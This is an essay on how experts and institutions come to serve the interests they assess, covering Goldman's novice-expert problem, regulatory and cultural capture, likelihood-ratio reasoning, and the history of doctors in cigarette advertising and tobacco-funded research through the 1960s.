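# How experts and trusted institutions come to serve the interests they assess: tobacco advertising and the case of AI

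## Relying on experts and what capture means

People who buy a medicine, a cigarette or a piece of software can rarely test whether it is safe. They rely on doctors, scientists, journals and regulators to judge it, which gives sellers a reason to influence those judges. A doctor's approval may increase sales more than any claim the seller could make itself. Economists and political scientists use the term "capture" when judges regularly serve the interests of those they judge, which can happen without bribes or lies. Cigarette makers used doctors' reputations in their advertisements from the 1920s. Capture is now also a concern in artificial intelligence (AI), where many of the people who best understand the newest systems work for the companies that sell them.

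The problem of knowing which experts to trust is much older than advertising. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces it to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. A patient who could check the doctor's reasoning would hardly need the doctor, so the patient has to judge the speaker instead of the claim. But a seller can often pay for or arrange the signs people use to judge speakers, such as a title, a university post or the agreement of colleagues.

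### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman considers a deliberately narrow case, in which two apparent experts contradict each other and a novice has neither an opinion in the field that she would trust nor the time to become an expert. He asks whether she can have good reason to believe one more than the other. John Hardwig, another philosopher, had called a layperson's trust in an expert necessarily blind. Goldman thinks the novice can sometimes do better, and he lists five kinds of evidence that might help her: the arguments the two experts give, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two (including their formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

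Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because much of what they say is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she cannot tell whether it is true. She can still observe how experts respond to each other. If one answers every point and the other never offers a rebuttal, that is some sign that the first knows more, though practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression without knowing more.

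Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best resource, because a statement that only experts can assess today can become one that anyone can check later. Almost nobody can work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone who is there that day will know. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things earns the trust of people who could never reproduce the calculation. However, novices often cannot get at the record. A juror, for example, has no chance to look up an expert witness's past performance. And when a product does its harm over decades, the evidence that an expert was wrong arrives too late for the people who bought it.

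An expert's interests are often among the easier things for an outsider to find out. Goldman holds that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the rival, and nothing else to go on, she is justified in trusting the rival more. In his account, bias can colour even a sincere opinion. An expert witness whom defendants regularly hire, for example, has a stake in testifying strongly because her reputation with future clients depends on it. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap does not by itself show that anyone slanted a result, since companies may prefer to sponsor studies of drugs they already expect to do well.

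Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through an entire field. Researchers competing for funds might habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders, and a novice would find this very hard to detect. She also couldn't rely on the colleagues who agree with an expert or the authorities who certified him, because they would share the bias. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed", and that seems right. A novice can do better than blind trust, but mostly when she can compare experts and at least one of them is unbiased.

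### Conflict of interest and capture

Medical institutions write rules about conflicts of interest, so they have had to define them carefully. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a US expert committee distinguishes a professional's primary interest, such as the welfare of patients or the integrity of research, from secondary interests, such as money, promotion, recognition or favours to friends. A conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about the primary one, whether or not any influence occurs. Most secondary interests are legitimate, and rules concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship. The committee also cites research suggesting that small gifts can sway decisions and that people may not notice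 the influence on themselves.

Professionals often take offence at the term, and the committee answers two of their usual replies. One is "look at my record: I would never let money affect my decisions". But outsiders can rarely work out a motive from the many small judgments that go into a study or a prescription, and seriously trying to would invade people's privacy. The other is "judge my results and leave my finances out of it". Many people affected by a professional's decision cannot judge the results, and others may be able to only after the damage is done. Rules on conflicts of interest exist largely because the public is in the same position as Goldman's novice.

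Capture, in its broad sense, occurs when a person or body meant to assess an interest regularly serves that interest instead, whether or not anyone intends it. A conflict of interest is a risk that this will happen.

The economic theory of capture goes back to George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He reasoned that a few firms each gain enough from a favourable rule to spend heavily on getting it, while each voter loses too little to find out about it, even when the total loss is large. He put the cost to Americans of quotas on imported oil, for example, at $5 billion or more a year. He thought preaching to regulators would change nothing as long as their political support and rewards depended on how well they served the industry.

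Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that political scientists and historians had described agencies working for the industries they regulated before Stigler did, and that his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler added an explanation of why this happens, but he overstated the phenomenon, and his statistical evidence was thin. For example, he found that American states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed hardest with trains, and he attributed this to the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese note that the limits could instead reflect public safety, since states with long railway hauls are thinly populated and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there.

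Later scholars have tried to set a stricter standard for claims of capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Very little of the traditional evidence meets this standard. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote in a letter that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one interested observer predicted it. They also distinguish strong capture, where the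 public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced, from weak capture, where the industry's influence reduces the public benefit without eliminating it.

Carpenter and Moss's definition is narrower than the broad one because it requires intent. That standard is sensible for accusing an industry of subverting an agency, but it excludes cases where a body drifts toward the people it assesses without anyone planning it. James Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, argues that industries get friendly policies partly through social relationships and status. ProMarket, an online publication of the Stigler Center, summarises his three mechanisms: regulators lean toward the positions of people they see as part of their own group, people they regard as having higher status, and people in their social networks. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review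 of 39 works, supports this emphasis, finding that in established democracies the threat usually has less to do with bribery than with such social processes. Kwak concedes that cultural capture is hard to prove because any regulatory decision has many causes. The broad definition therefore covers more cases but makes false accusations easier, so Carpenter and Moss's demand for evidence of an actual shift is worth keeping even if one drops their demand for intent.

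The effect of capture also depends on who or what has come under the seller's influence. Rivals can answer a single expert's bad opinions, but if a whole profession leans the same way, there may be few rivals left. In *Preventing Economists' Capture*, the economist Luigi Zingales (2014) argued that the forces economists use to explain the capture of regulators should also affect economists. He reported that business-school faculty write papers more favourable to company management, and that economics journals are more likely to publish papers with pro-management conclusions. Journals can distort what readers learn through their choice of papers, even if every author is impartial. The finding about journals is suggestive at best, however, because the pro-management papers may have been better, and a critic would want a separate measure of quality before calling this capture. A regulator can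 compel people, so when it errs in the seller's favour, the error binds even those who never trusted it.

### How credibility reaches the seller

A seller can obtain the benefit of expert credibility by at least four routes, and they leave different traces.

The easiest way for a company to exploit trust in experts is to use a profession's image. An advertisement with a figure in a white coat suggests medical approval even though no doctor has assessed the product. The company doesn't need to corrupt an expert, and there is no assessment for other doctors to refute.

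Funding research costs more and gives the sponsor something more substantial. The sponsor may influence the question, the comparison or the wording of the conclusion. Or it may simply fund researchers whose honest methods or views already favour it, which is called selective funding. These researchers don't change their minds, but they have larger laboratories than they would otherwise have had. Both practices can produce sponsorship bias, a systematic difference between the conclusions of sponsored research and those of comparable independent research.

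A seller can also choose which experts the public hears, without influencing the research itself. If three of ten sound studies happen to suit the company, it can send only those three to journalists and politicians. This misleads them even though the scientists are honest and the quoted results are genuine. Disclosing who funded the three studies would not reveal this selective sharing, because the company need not have funded any of them.

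Capture happens most slowly through dependence. A journal may need advertising income, and a professional society may need donations. In a shorter Chicago Booth article, also titled *Preventing Economists’ Capture*, Zingales says that regulators' skills are specific to one industry and that many of the best jobs open to them are inside it. Researchers often need data, and access to private company data gives them an advantage over other scholars. In The Politic's *An Interview with Luigi Zingales*, he says that companies give data only to people who study the aspects the company wants to promote, citing Uber as an example. Even if an economist analyses the data with complete integrity, the company has still decided which questions get answered.

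### How much an assurance should move a listener

Both the sincere witness and the honest economist raise the question of how much to discount what they say. Probability theory has a standard measure for this, the likelihood ratio, which Goldman also uses. It is the probability that the expert would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that the expert would make it if the claim were false. A listener starts with some odds that the claim is true and multiplies them by the ratio:

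odds after hearing the expert = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a buyer thinks a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Says "safe" if the product is safe | Says "safe" if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of safety after hearing "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | about 90% |
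| Paid expert | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | about 58% |

The two experts are equally good at recognising safe products and differ only in how often they would clear a dangerous one. An expert's assurance is informative only to the extent that the expert would have withheld it if the product were dangerous. The white coat in the advertisement is the extreme case, because the seller would run the same picture whether or not the product was safe. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the buyer's estimate that the product is safe should stay at 50%.

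The formula does not depend on whether the expert is honest. A paid expert may believe everything he says. The company may have picked him because he has always demanded very strong proof of harm, or he may weigh the evidence toward the conclusion he would like without noticing it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The buyer's calculation is the same in all these cases. The paid assurance still raises the probability of safety a little, so discounting it is not the same as rejecting it because of who makes it.

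A warning from the same man is stronger evidence than his approval. He warns about 5% of safe products and 30% of unsafe ones, so his warning multiplies the odds of danger by 6 and lowers the probability of safety to about 14%. If his loyalties also made him slower to raise false alarms, so that he cleared 99% of safe products, the factor would be 30, higher than the 18 for a warning from the independent expert in this example. This is why a statement against the speaker's own interest usually deserves more weight than one that serves it.

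In real cases, the 70% is the hard number to get. Friedberg's 38% and 5% do not provide it, because they measure how often each group of studies was unfavourable without showing how often the drugs deserved an unfavourable result.

According to Goldman, a second expert who agrees with the first adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A follower who would repeat the first opinion either way adds nothing, however reliable that opinion is. With the figures above, it would take eight paid experts, each reaching his view separately, to outweigh one independent expert. If all eight repeat the same company summary, they count as one and leave the buyer at 58%.

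## 1926 to 1953: doctors in cigarette advertising

By the late 1920s smoking was becoming an ordinary American habit, but people still worried about what it did to their throats and lungs. According to a common medical theory, chronic irritation of tissue caused cancer. A company that called its cigarettes "less irritating" could therefore reassure smokers about both coughs and cancer without mentioning cancer. From 1926 to the early 1950s several companies used doctors to support such claims.

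In *The Doctors' Choice Is America's Choice* (American Journal of Public Health, 2006), the historians Martha Gardner and Allan Brandt traced these campaigns through company files and old advertisements. Both had consulted for the US Justice Department in its lawsuit against Philip Morris and other defendants, and Brandt had also served as an expert witness. This work, which they disclose at the end of the article, gives them a conflict of interest, but readers can check much of their account against the company documents they cite.

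### Lucky Strike counts its doctors

The American Tobacco Company, which made the leading brand, Lucky Strike, was the first to cite doctors. In 1926, 1927 and 1928 its advertising agency, Lord, Thomas and Logan, sent physicians cartons of Luckies and asked whether they were "less irritating to sensitive and tender throats than other cigarettes". In the covering letter, the advertising executive Thomas Logan praised the "toasting" of the tobacco and said many people had told the agency they could smoke Luckies in perfect comfort. The agency therefore gave the doctors a gift and suggested the answer it wanted when it asked the question. According to Gardner and Brandt, toasting did not differ significantly from the way other companies cured their tobacco.

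In 1927 the company claimed that 11,105 physicians endorsed Luckies. In 1930 it raised the number to 20,679 in an advertisement showing a smiling, white-haired man in a white coat, and noted in small print that an accounting firm had "checked and certified" the figure. The accountants could confirm how many doctors had said yes, but not whether the doctors were right. The number is also hard to interpret without knowing how many doctors received cartons. If the agency wrote to 25,000, most agreed, but if it wrote to 100,000, nearly four in five disagreed or never answered. The doctors had also all read the same sales letter before replying, which made their agreement weaker evidence than 20,679 separate judgments would have been.

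In 1927 Lloyd Paul Stryker, legal counsel to the Medical Society of the State of New York, objected to medical endorsements in the society's journal. He argued that actors could endorse whatever they liked, but a medical recommendation led people to assume a "painstaking and accurate inquiry" into the product. He could not find a rule of professional conduct that the endorsements definitely broke. Alan Blum, a later editor of the same journal, recounts the episode in *When "More Doctors Smoked Camels"* (1983).

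Medical ethics at the time discouraged doctors from advertising, so tobacco companies often hired handsome models and dressed them as physicians, according to Stanford Research into the Impact of Tobacco Advertising.

It is hard to say how much the doctors' endorsements increased cigarette sales, because they were a small part of a very large campaign, which also urged women to "Reach for a Lucky instead of a sweet" to stay slim. Time's *Curb on Advertising* gives an estimate of $12.3 million for advertising Luckies alone, when the company's total sales were about $200 million a year.

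### Philip Morris cites research

Philip Morris, a newcomer to the market in the mid-1930s, cited experiments rather than the opinions American Tobacco had used. To keep its tobacco moist, Philip Morris used diethylene glycol instead of the glycerine found in other brands, and it claimed that this made its cigarettes less irritating.

The claim rested largely on a 1935 article in the New York State Journal of Medicine by the Columbia University pharmacologist Michael Mulinos and a colleague. They put a solution of cigarette smoke into rabbits' eyes and timed the swelling, which lasted an average of 8 minutes with Philip Morris cigarettes and 45 minutes with ordinary ones. Gardner and Brandt report that Philip Morris had sponsored the researchers. The record they describe does not show whether the company influenced the results or selectively funded scientists who already favoured the additive.

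The difference between 8 and 45 minutes is large, but it was measured in rabbits' eyes. A smoker who relied on it had to assume that a human throat reacts to smoke as a rabbit's eye reacts to a solution. Another doctor, Sharlit, challenged this assumption in the same journal, pointing out that nerve endings in the nose detect irritating smoke far better than the eye does. When he and several others drew smoke from cigarettes made with diethylene glycol up through their noses, they found it "quite as irritating" as any other. His test was small and informal, so it didn't settle the matter either. Howard Ballenger's 1939 findings also contradicted Mulinos, and the research director of American Tobacco disputed the results in private letters, though he worked for a competitor.

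Philip Morris nevertheless presented the results to the public as settled. In a 1937 advertisement in the Saturday Evening Post, its mascot, the bellhop Johnny Roventini, announced that when smokers changed to Philip Morris, "every case of irritation" cleared up or improved. The article on the rabbit study, however, had said that cigarette smoke might play some part in any patient's throat trouble. Blum takes this to mean that the researchers blamed smoking whatever the brand, although the sentence he quotes is more guarded. In January 1943 the company printed a disclaimer saying that it did not claim its cigarettes cured irritation, but it went on calling them less irritating. Blum thinks Sharlit's criticism prompted the disclaimer.

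Philip Morris also used the research to persuade doctors. It offered them reprints of the studies and free packs of cigarettes, and its representatives visited medical conventions and private offices. A 1936 profile of the company in Fortune magazine explained the purpose openly: doctors who smoked Philip Morris would set an example, and doctors who remembered Mulinos's findings would tell coughing patients to switch. Patients would hear this advice from their own physicians and would probably never learn who had paid for the experiment.

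Suggesting a different brand also spared the doctor an argument with a patient who would not quit. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's online exhibition *Diabetic Bread, Goat's Milk Formula, Soda, Suntan Lamps, and Cigarettes* includes a 1948 Philip Morris advertisement from the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA). The company conceded that a physician might advise a patient with a bad throat not to smoke, but added that if the patient persisted, many eminent specialists suggested changing to Philip Morris.

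### Camel asks doctors what they smoke

R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camels, set up a Medical Relations Division in the early 1940s. The division was part of the company's advertising agency, William Esty, and its mailing address was the agency's side door. A. Grant Clarke, who directed it for many years, had no medical or scientific training. He corresponded with researchers studying smoking, and the division financed studies that Reynolds then cited in advertisements. Reynolds claimed that Camels burned more slowly than other brands and so gave smokers less nicotine, but the main article it cited did not deal with Camels specifically.

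In January 1946 Reynolds launched the slogan "More doctors smoke Camels than any other cigarette". The company said that three independent research organisations had asked 113,597 doctors which brand they smoked. According to Gardner and Brandt, the advertising agency's own employees had questioned the doctors, at medical conferences and in their offices, and most of the doctors appear to have just received free cartons of Camels. In a passage from his 2007 book *The Cigarette Century* that UNC Libraries reproduce, Brandt describes how Clarke gave out Camels at conventions and pollsters then asked doctors which brand they were carrying.

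The evidence that doctors received free Camels just before the survey is good but not conclusive. Gardner and Brandt cite a liability summary from 1986 and a memo from 1953, and they hedge their account. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *The "More Doctors Smoke Camels" Campaign* is more cautious still, and treats it as unknown whether this happened. In 1946 a physician, Howard Behrman, asked Reynolds for details. The advertising executive W. T. Smither assured him that the interviewers had mixed the cigarette question with others about journals, conventions and consumer products, and that three separate surveys had produced similar findings. Mixing in other questions might have stopped doctors from guessing the sponsor. But the similar findings don't rule out bias, because free Camels before each survey would have pushed all three results the same way.

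Even a perfect survey of doctors' preferred brands would have given smokers almost no evidence about safety. Camel was one of the most popular brands in the country. If doctors chose cigarettes much as everyone else did, Camel would have done well among them whether it was safer or more dangerous than its rivals. The likelihood ratio for the claim that Camels were safer is therefore close to 1.

Reynolds's executives understood the difference between what doctors smoked and what they advised. In a June 1946 memo, they warned the agency that the text must not "intimate that doctors recommended smoking of CAMELS" or that Camels were good for health. They also quickly dropped the line "Every doctor in private practice was asked", because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, was already challenging cigarette makers' health claims.

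Reynolds could use pictures to suggest that Camels were healthy without saying so in the text. One advertisement from 1946 showed a five-year-old girl in a doctor's office with the caption "I'm going to grow a hundred years old", and below it Reynolds thanked medical science for longer lives. Every sentence in such an advertisement could be true, and most readers could still conclude that Camels were a healthy choice. Reynolds had been less careful when it addressed doctors. In a 1942 advertisement in the New York journal, it told them that recommending Camels could help them win a patient's cooperation.

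### What the profession received

Medical journals earned money from cigarette advertising. After Stryker's protest, the New York State Journal of Medicine adopted advertising standards in 1928 and promised readers that it would select advertisements and require proof. It never announced a change to these standards, but it printed its first cigarette advertisement in 1933. Over the next two decades it accepted more than 600 pages of cigarette advertisements from the six major tobacco companies. JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine also sold space to cigarette makers. Gardner and Brandt say the income helped keep medical organisations solvent during the Great Depression, but they give no sums, so it is hard to judge how much any one journal depended on it.

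In a 2025 version of the *Diabetic Bread* exhibition, Blum, who directs the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, blames JAMA's editor Morris Fishbein for opening the journal to cigarette advertisers. Fishbein campaigned against medical quackery while building up JAMA's advertising business. After losing his post in 1949, he became a paid consultant to P. Lorillard, the maker of Kent cigarettes.

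Blum believes the companies "were buying complacency". He found little if any criticism of cigarette advertising in the New York journal during the 20 years it ran the advertisements, and he says the same of JAMA. This fits his explanation, but editors who smoked and saw no harm in it would have been just as quiet without the money. JAMA also published major reviews on smoking and lung cancer as early as 1941, and in 1950 it published one of the studies that most damaged the industry. So the advertising did not keep research out of the journal. If it had an effect, it more likely discouraged editors from asking whether they should sell the space.

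Tobacco companies gave individual doctors hospitality and free cigarettes. At the 1942 convention of the American Medical Association (AMA), which publishes JAMA, Philip Morris provided a lounge where doctors could rest, read and smoke. Reynolds exhibited what it called a dramatic visualisation of how the body absorbs nicotine. At the 1947 convention in Atlantic City, the writer Bernard DeVoto saw doctors "lined up by the hundred" for free cigarettes. Researchers later ran experiments to test whether gifts of this size influence people's judgment.

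The companies also flattered doctors. During the Second World War, Reynolds portrayed military doctors as heroes who shared the soldiers' risks and deserved a Camel. In 1946 it showed a family doctor in pyjamas reaching for his bag to visit a patient at night. In 1947 and 1948 it honoured medical discoverers such as Robert Koch and Joseph Lister under the slogan "Experience is the best teacher". Gardner and Brandt point out that the praise came at a convenient time for doctors, who were about to fight President Truman's plans for national health insurance and needed the public's trust.

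### One patient at a time

Most American doctors smoked in the 1930s and 1940s, and many doubted that smoking caused disease. They thought some people could smoke safely while others could not, so a doctor should judge each case once symptoms appeared. Cigarette makers encouraged this view. Philip Morris used taglines such as "Every doctor is a doubter" and "Doctor as judge", and Reynolds told physicians in 1942 that the most significant medical data came from their own everyday records.

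A doctor's experience is a reasonable guide to sore throats, which a cigarette can irritate at once and which may improve soon after a patient stops smoking. It is a much worse guide to lung cancer, where a careful doctor could miss a tenfold difference in risk for a decade. Suppose, using invented figures, that a doctor has 1,000 adult patients, of whom 600 smoke, and that each year 5 in every 10,000 smokers develop lung cancer, while non-smokers develop it at a tenth of that rate. In ten years he would see about three cases among the smokers and probably none among the others. But three patients picked at random from his practice would all be smokers about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so the pattern could easily be chance. He would also have seen nearly 600 smokers without the disease.

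Researchers can detect such a difference by pooling cases from many doctors. The American study by Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham, published in JAMA in 1950, covered 684 proven cases of lung cancer. By praising clinical judgment, the companies directed doctors to the kind of evidence least likely to reveal the worst harm.

Reynolds later invited smokers to judge for themselves too. A 1949 advertisement in medical journals cited unnamed "noted throat specialists" who had examined Camel smokers every week and found "not one single case of throat irritation". It also showed Sylvia MacNeill, a secretary, who had made her own 30-day test. In a version for popular magazines, an estate agent said she didn't need her doctor's report to know Camels were mild. Smokers could notice a sore throat within 30 days, but not a disease that may take decades to appear.

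Gardner and Brandt argue that such advertisements worked to subvert the new population studies by putting individual judgment first. That may describe their effect, but it is less convincing as the companies' original aim, because Reynolds began the 30-day tests before the main studies appeared in 1950. The science was also still unsettled when doctors trusted their own experience in the 1940s. Some researchers had already suggested a possible link with cancer. Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, for example, discussed chronic irritation as a cause in a 1939 paper on lung surgery. But the evidence was much thinner than it became after 1950.

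### How doctors left the advertisements

In 1950 Wynder and Graham in the United States and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain published studies connecting smoking with lung cancer. In 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger reported producing cancer in the laboratory with cigarette tar. Time and Reader's Digest reported such findings, and cigarette sales and tobacco share prices fell. Once people feared cancer, a company that called its own brand safer reminded them that cigarettes might be dangerous. The main companies agreed on a joint strategy in December 1953, and their public relations firm advised them all to stop claiming that their brands were safer.

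The FTC contributed, but slowly. It issued a complaint against Reynolds in 1943 but did not decide the case until March 1950, so Reynolds ran the first four years of the "More doctors" campaign while the case was open. The decision, *In the Matter of R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (1950), found that no two people take in the same amount of smoke or experience the same effects from the same number of cigarettes. Doctors had used this kind of variation to argue that each smoker needed an individual assessment, but it was equally a reason to reject a company's promise that its cigarettes would never irritate anyone's throat. *Time* reported that the FTC had labelled that promise false and misleading, along with claims that cigarettes aided digestion and soothed the nerves.

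JAMA decided in 1953 to stop accepting cigarette advertisements, and the AMA banned cigarette companies from exhibiting at its conventions. The AMA explained in a letter to the companies that many of the physicians it had surveyed disapproved of cigarette advertisements in medical journals. Other advertisers had also come to dislike seeing their products next to cigarettes, so the AMA had commercial as well as medical reasons to change its policy.

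Lorillard's advertising for its new filter cigarette, Kent, caused the open break. In advertisements addressed to doctors, the company asked why Kent's "Micronite" filter gave so much more protection than any other, and reported that thousands of physicians had watched a demonstration at a recent AMA convention. JAMA's editors replied in April 1954 with an editorial, "Cigarette Hucksterism and the AMA", in which they called the campaign an "unauthorized and medically unethical use" of the association's prestige. Dr. Irving Wright then wrote to JAMA about a patient with a blood vessel disease who had relapsed after a Kent advertisement led him to start smoking again.

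However, the AMA had sold advertising space to cigarette makers for two decades and had welcomed them at its conventions, which helped them look as if they had its approval. The editorial attacked the misuse of the AMA's name, but the AMA did not publicly acknowledge the harms of smoking until 1978.

The filter may have been dangerous. Lorillard boasted that hospitals used the same material to clean the air in operating rooms, but it never disclosed what Micronite contained. Blum presents evidence that it contained asbestos. In 1953 a man worked for nine months in a factory that made cigarette filters from blue asbestos and acetate, and doctors later published his case. One of the doctors and a second source told Blum that the filters were for Lorillard, although Blum allows that they might have differed from the ones in Kents.

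The last notable advertisement of this kind in popular magazines appeared in 1954. Liggett and Myers, which had stayed out of the other companies' joint programme, had the film star Fredric March recommend its L&M filter cigarettes as "Just what the doctor ordered!" He relied on a letter from a "Dr Darkis", a research chemist.

The studies were only one reason that doctors disappeared from cigarette advertisements. Blum notes that companies were moving their budgets from medical journals to television. *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (Calfee, 1985) connects the end of health claims with guidelines that the FTC issued in 1955. The New York journal printed its last cigarette advertisement in January 1955.

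Doctors also began to give up cigarettes. In Massachusetts, nearly 52% of physicians said in 1954 that they smoked regularly, and 39% said so in 1959. The share smoking at least a pack a day fell from over 30% to 18%. For a patient, this was better evidence than the Camel survey, because these doctors were giving up a habit they presumably enjoyed and no company was paying them to quit. Few patients would have seen the figures, though.

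The exact level is less certain than the decline. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* (Smith, 2008) gives an overall rate of only 35% for the same 1954 survey, but 45% for the specialty with the lowest rate, so the two figures cannot use the same definition of a smoker. The lower one may leave out pipes and cigars, since researchers of the period often counted these differently. The decline was uneven. In a group of 45 American physicians whom other researchers followed for 20 years, smoking fell only from 46% in 1953 to 43% in 1957. Across the 57 studies Smith reviewed, the rate fell from around 40% in the 1960s to below 10% in the 1980s.

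## 1953 to 1978: tobacco-funded research and the American Medical Association

After the cancer studies of 1950 to 1953, doctors in advertisements could no longer do much to reassure smokers. The companies needed scientists who would dispute the studies, so they began to pay for research. On 14 December 1953 the heads of the biggest tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York with Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm. Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, organised the meeting, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

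The historian Allan Brandt describes the firm's reasoning in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*. John Hill, who led the firm and had given up smoking for his health in the early 1940s, thought advertising could not restore confidence because everyone knew advertisers served themselves, while people saw scientists as disinterested. His staff rejected both personal attacks on the cancer researchers and blanket assurances that cigarettes were safe. They looked instead for scientists who already doubted the link with cancer, distrusted statistical methods or had another theory of the disease, so the plan did not require changing any scientist's mind.

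### The Frank Statement

On 4 January 1954 the industry published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, which reached an estimated 43 million people. Fourteen companies and groups of growers and warehouse owners sponsored it. They said that medical research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, the authorities did not agree on the cause, and there was no proof that smoking was a cause. According to *TIRC Announced*, they also believed their products were "not injurious to health" and accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility above every other consideration in their business.

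They then promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", to put a scientist of unimpeachable integrity in charge of it, and to appoint an advisory board of scientists with no interest in the cigarette business.

Some of the statement was defensible in January 1954. Experiments on mice did not settle what happens in people, and some eminent doctors did doubt the link. The companies' argument about the statistics, that they could apply equally well to many other aspects of modern life, was weaker. That is a fair objection to a comparison of national trends, because cars and factory smoke spread over the same decades as cigarettes. But it has much less force against studies like Doll and Hill's, which compared patients with and without lung cancer, because both groups lived in the same modern world.

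### How the research committee worked

The companies outwardly kept their promises. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC), renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, and chose Clarence Cook Little, the founder of a well-known laboratory in Maine, as its leading scientist. He chaired the advisory board from 1954 and took the title of scientific director in 1959, according to SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records that his deputy, Robert Hockett, had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation. Hill & Knowlton ran the TIRC from day to day and housed it one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building.

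The TIRC then gave grants for real research, mostly on subjects other than smoking. In 1959 Little listed its research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. He did not name smoking, though he may have counted it as an environmental factor. All six are reasonable subjects for a cancer researcher, and a scientist could take the money, work honestly and publish whatever he found.

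Finally, the industry told the public how much it was spending on research and claimed that the link between smoking and cancer was still unproven. The research funding it disclosed came to more than $300 million over about 40 years.

The choice of subjects matters because a failure to find proof that smoking causes cancer is evidence against the link only if the research tested for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that three independent projects had each tested the link, with an 80% chance of detecting it if it was real and a 5% chance of reporting it if it was not. All three would find nothing less than 1% of the time if smoking caused cancer (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and about 86% of the time if it did not (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Three negative results would therefore have been strong evidence for the companies' position, with a likelihood ratio of over 100. But if no project tests the link,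 the companies can truthfully say "our research has found no proof" whether or not smoking causes cancer. The statement is then not evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1), however much they spend on research.

People inside the industry criticised the TIRC. In 1958 someone at Liggett & Myers wrote that the constant "not proven" statements had thoroughly discredited it, and that its board supported almost no projects directly related to smoking and lung cancer. Liggett had stayed out of the joint programme, so it may have had a motive to criticise its rivals. The lawyers at Covington & Burling had no such motive when they advised the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation. In a confidential report of January 1963, they described most TIRC research as "diffuse" and not designed to test the case against cigarettes. This private admission went against their client's interest,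 so it deserves more weight than Liggett's complaint or the American Cancer Society's charge in 1958 that the TIRC existed to mislead smokers.

Mother Jones' *The scientist and the lawyer* (1996) reports that Helmut Wakeham, the research director of Philip Morris, urged his superiors in a memo of 18 February 1964 to abandon the industry's "past reticence with respect to medical research". Philip Morris had promised research ten years earlier, when it signed the Frank Statement. Wakeham's proposal angered the company's general counsel, Paul Smith.

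However, *Public Relations, Science, and Tobacco Harm*, by Forster, Bowden and colleagues, found that the TIRC's reviews of published studies of smoking and disease between 1954 and 1964 were "reasonably comprehensive, responsive, and unbiased". This is good evidence that the staff did not simply ignore unfavourable results. It does not show that the public learned of those results, and it makes ignorance a poor excuse for the industry's statements. Thorough reviews would also have been useful to a company that wanted to share only the favourable results, because it would have needed to know what all the results were.

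Hill & Knowlton was good at this selective sharing. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians in London concluded that smoking causes lung cancer and bronchitis. Carl Thompson, a vice president of the firm, boasted to a trade journal that its English associates had told it what to expect, so that the president of the Tobacco Institute had a reply ready for the press. The firm also knew in advance that a Mayo Clinic doctor, who may have been sincere, would challenge the case against tobacco at a meeting in Paris. *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024) describes these events, as well as a reference book of nearly 1,000 pages, compiled with the industry's financial support, that summarised more than 6,000 articles on tobacco. Most of the consultants who examined the book for the US Public Health Service judged its conclusions biased, so the service used it only as a guide to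 what scientists had published.

The US government sued the companies in 1999. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), the federal judge Gladys Kessler found that they had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers. She found that scientists had not reached a consensus on the link between smoking and disease before 1964. Someone could therefore have honestly doubted the link in 1954. But Kessler also found that the companies began a joint campaign in the 1950s to publicly deny the link, although they recognised it in their own documents. In a passage that Tobacco Tactics quotes, she called the TIRC "a sophisticated public relations vehicle".

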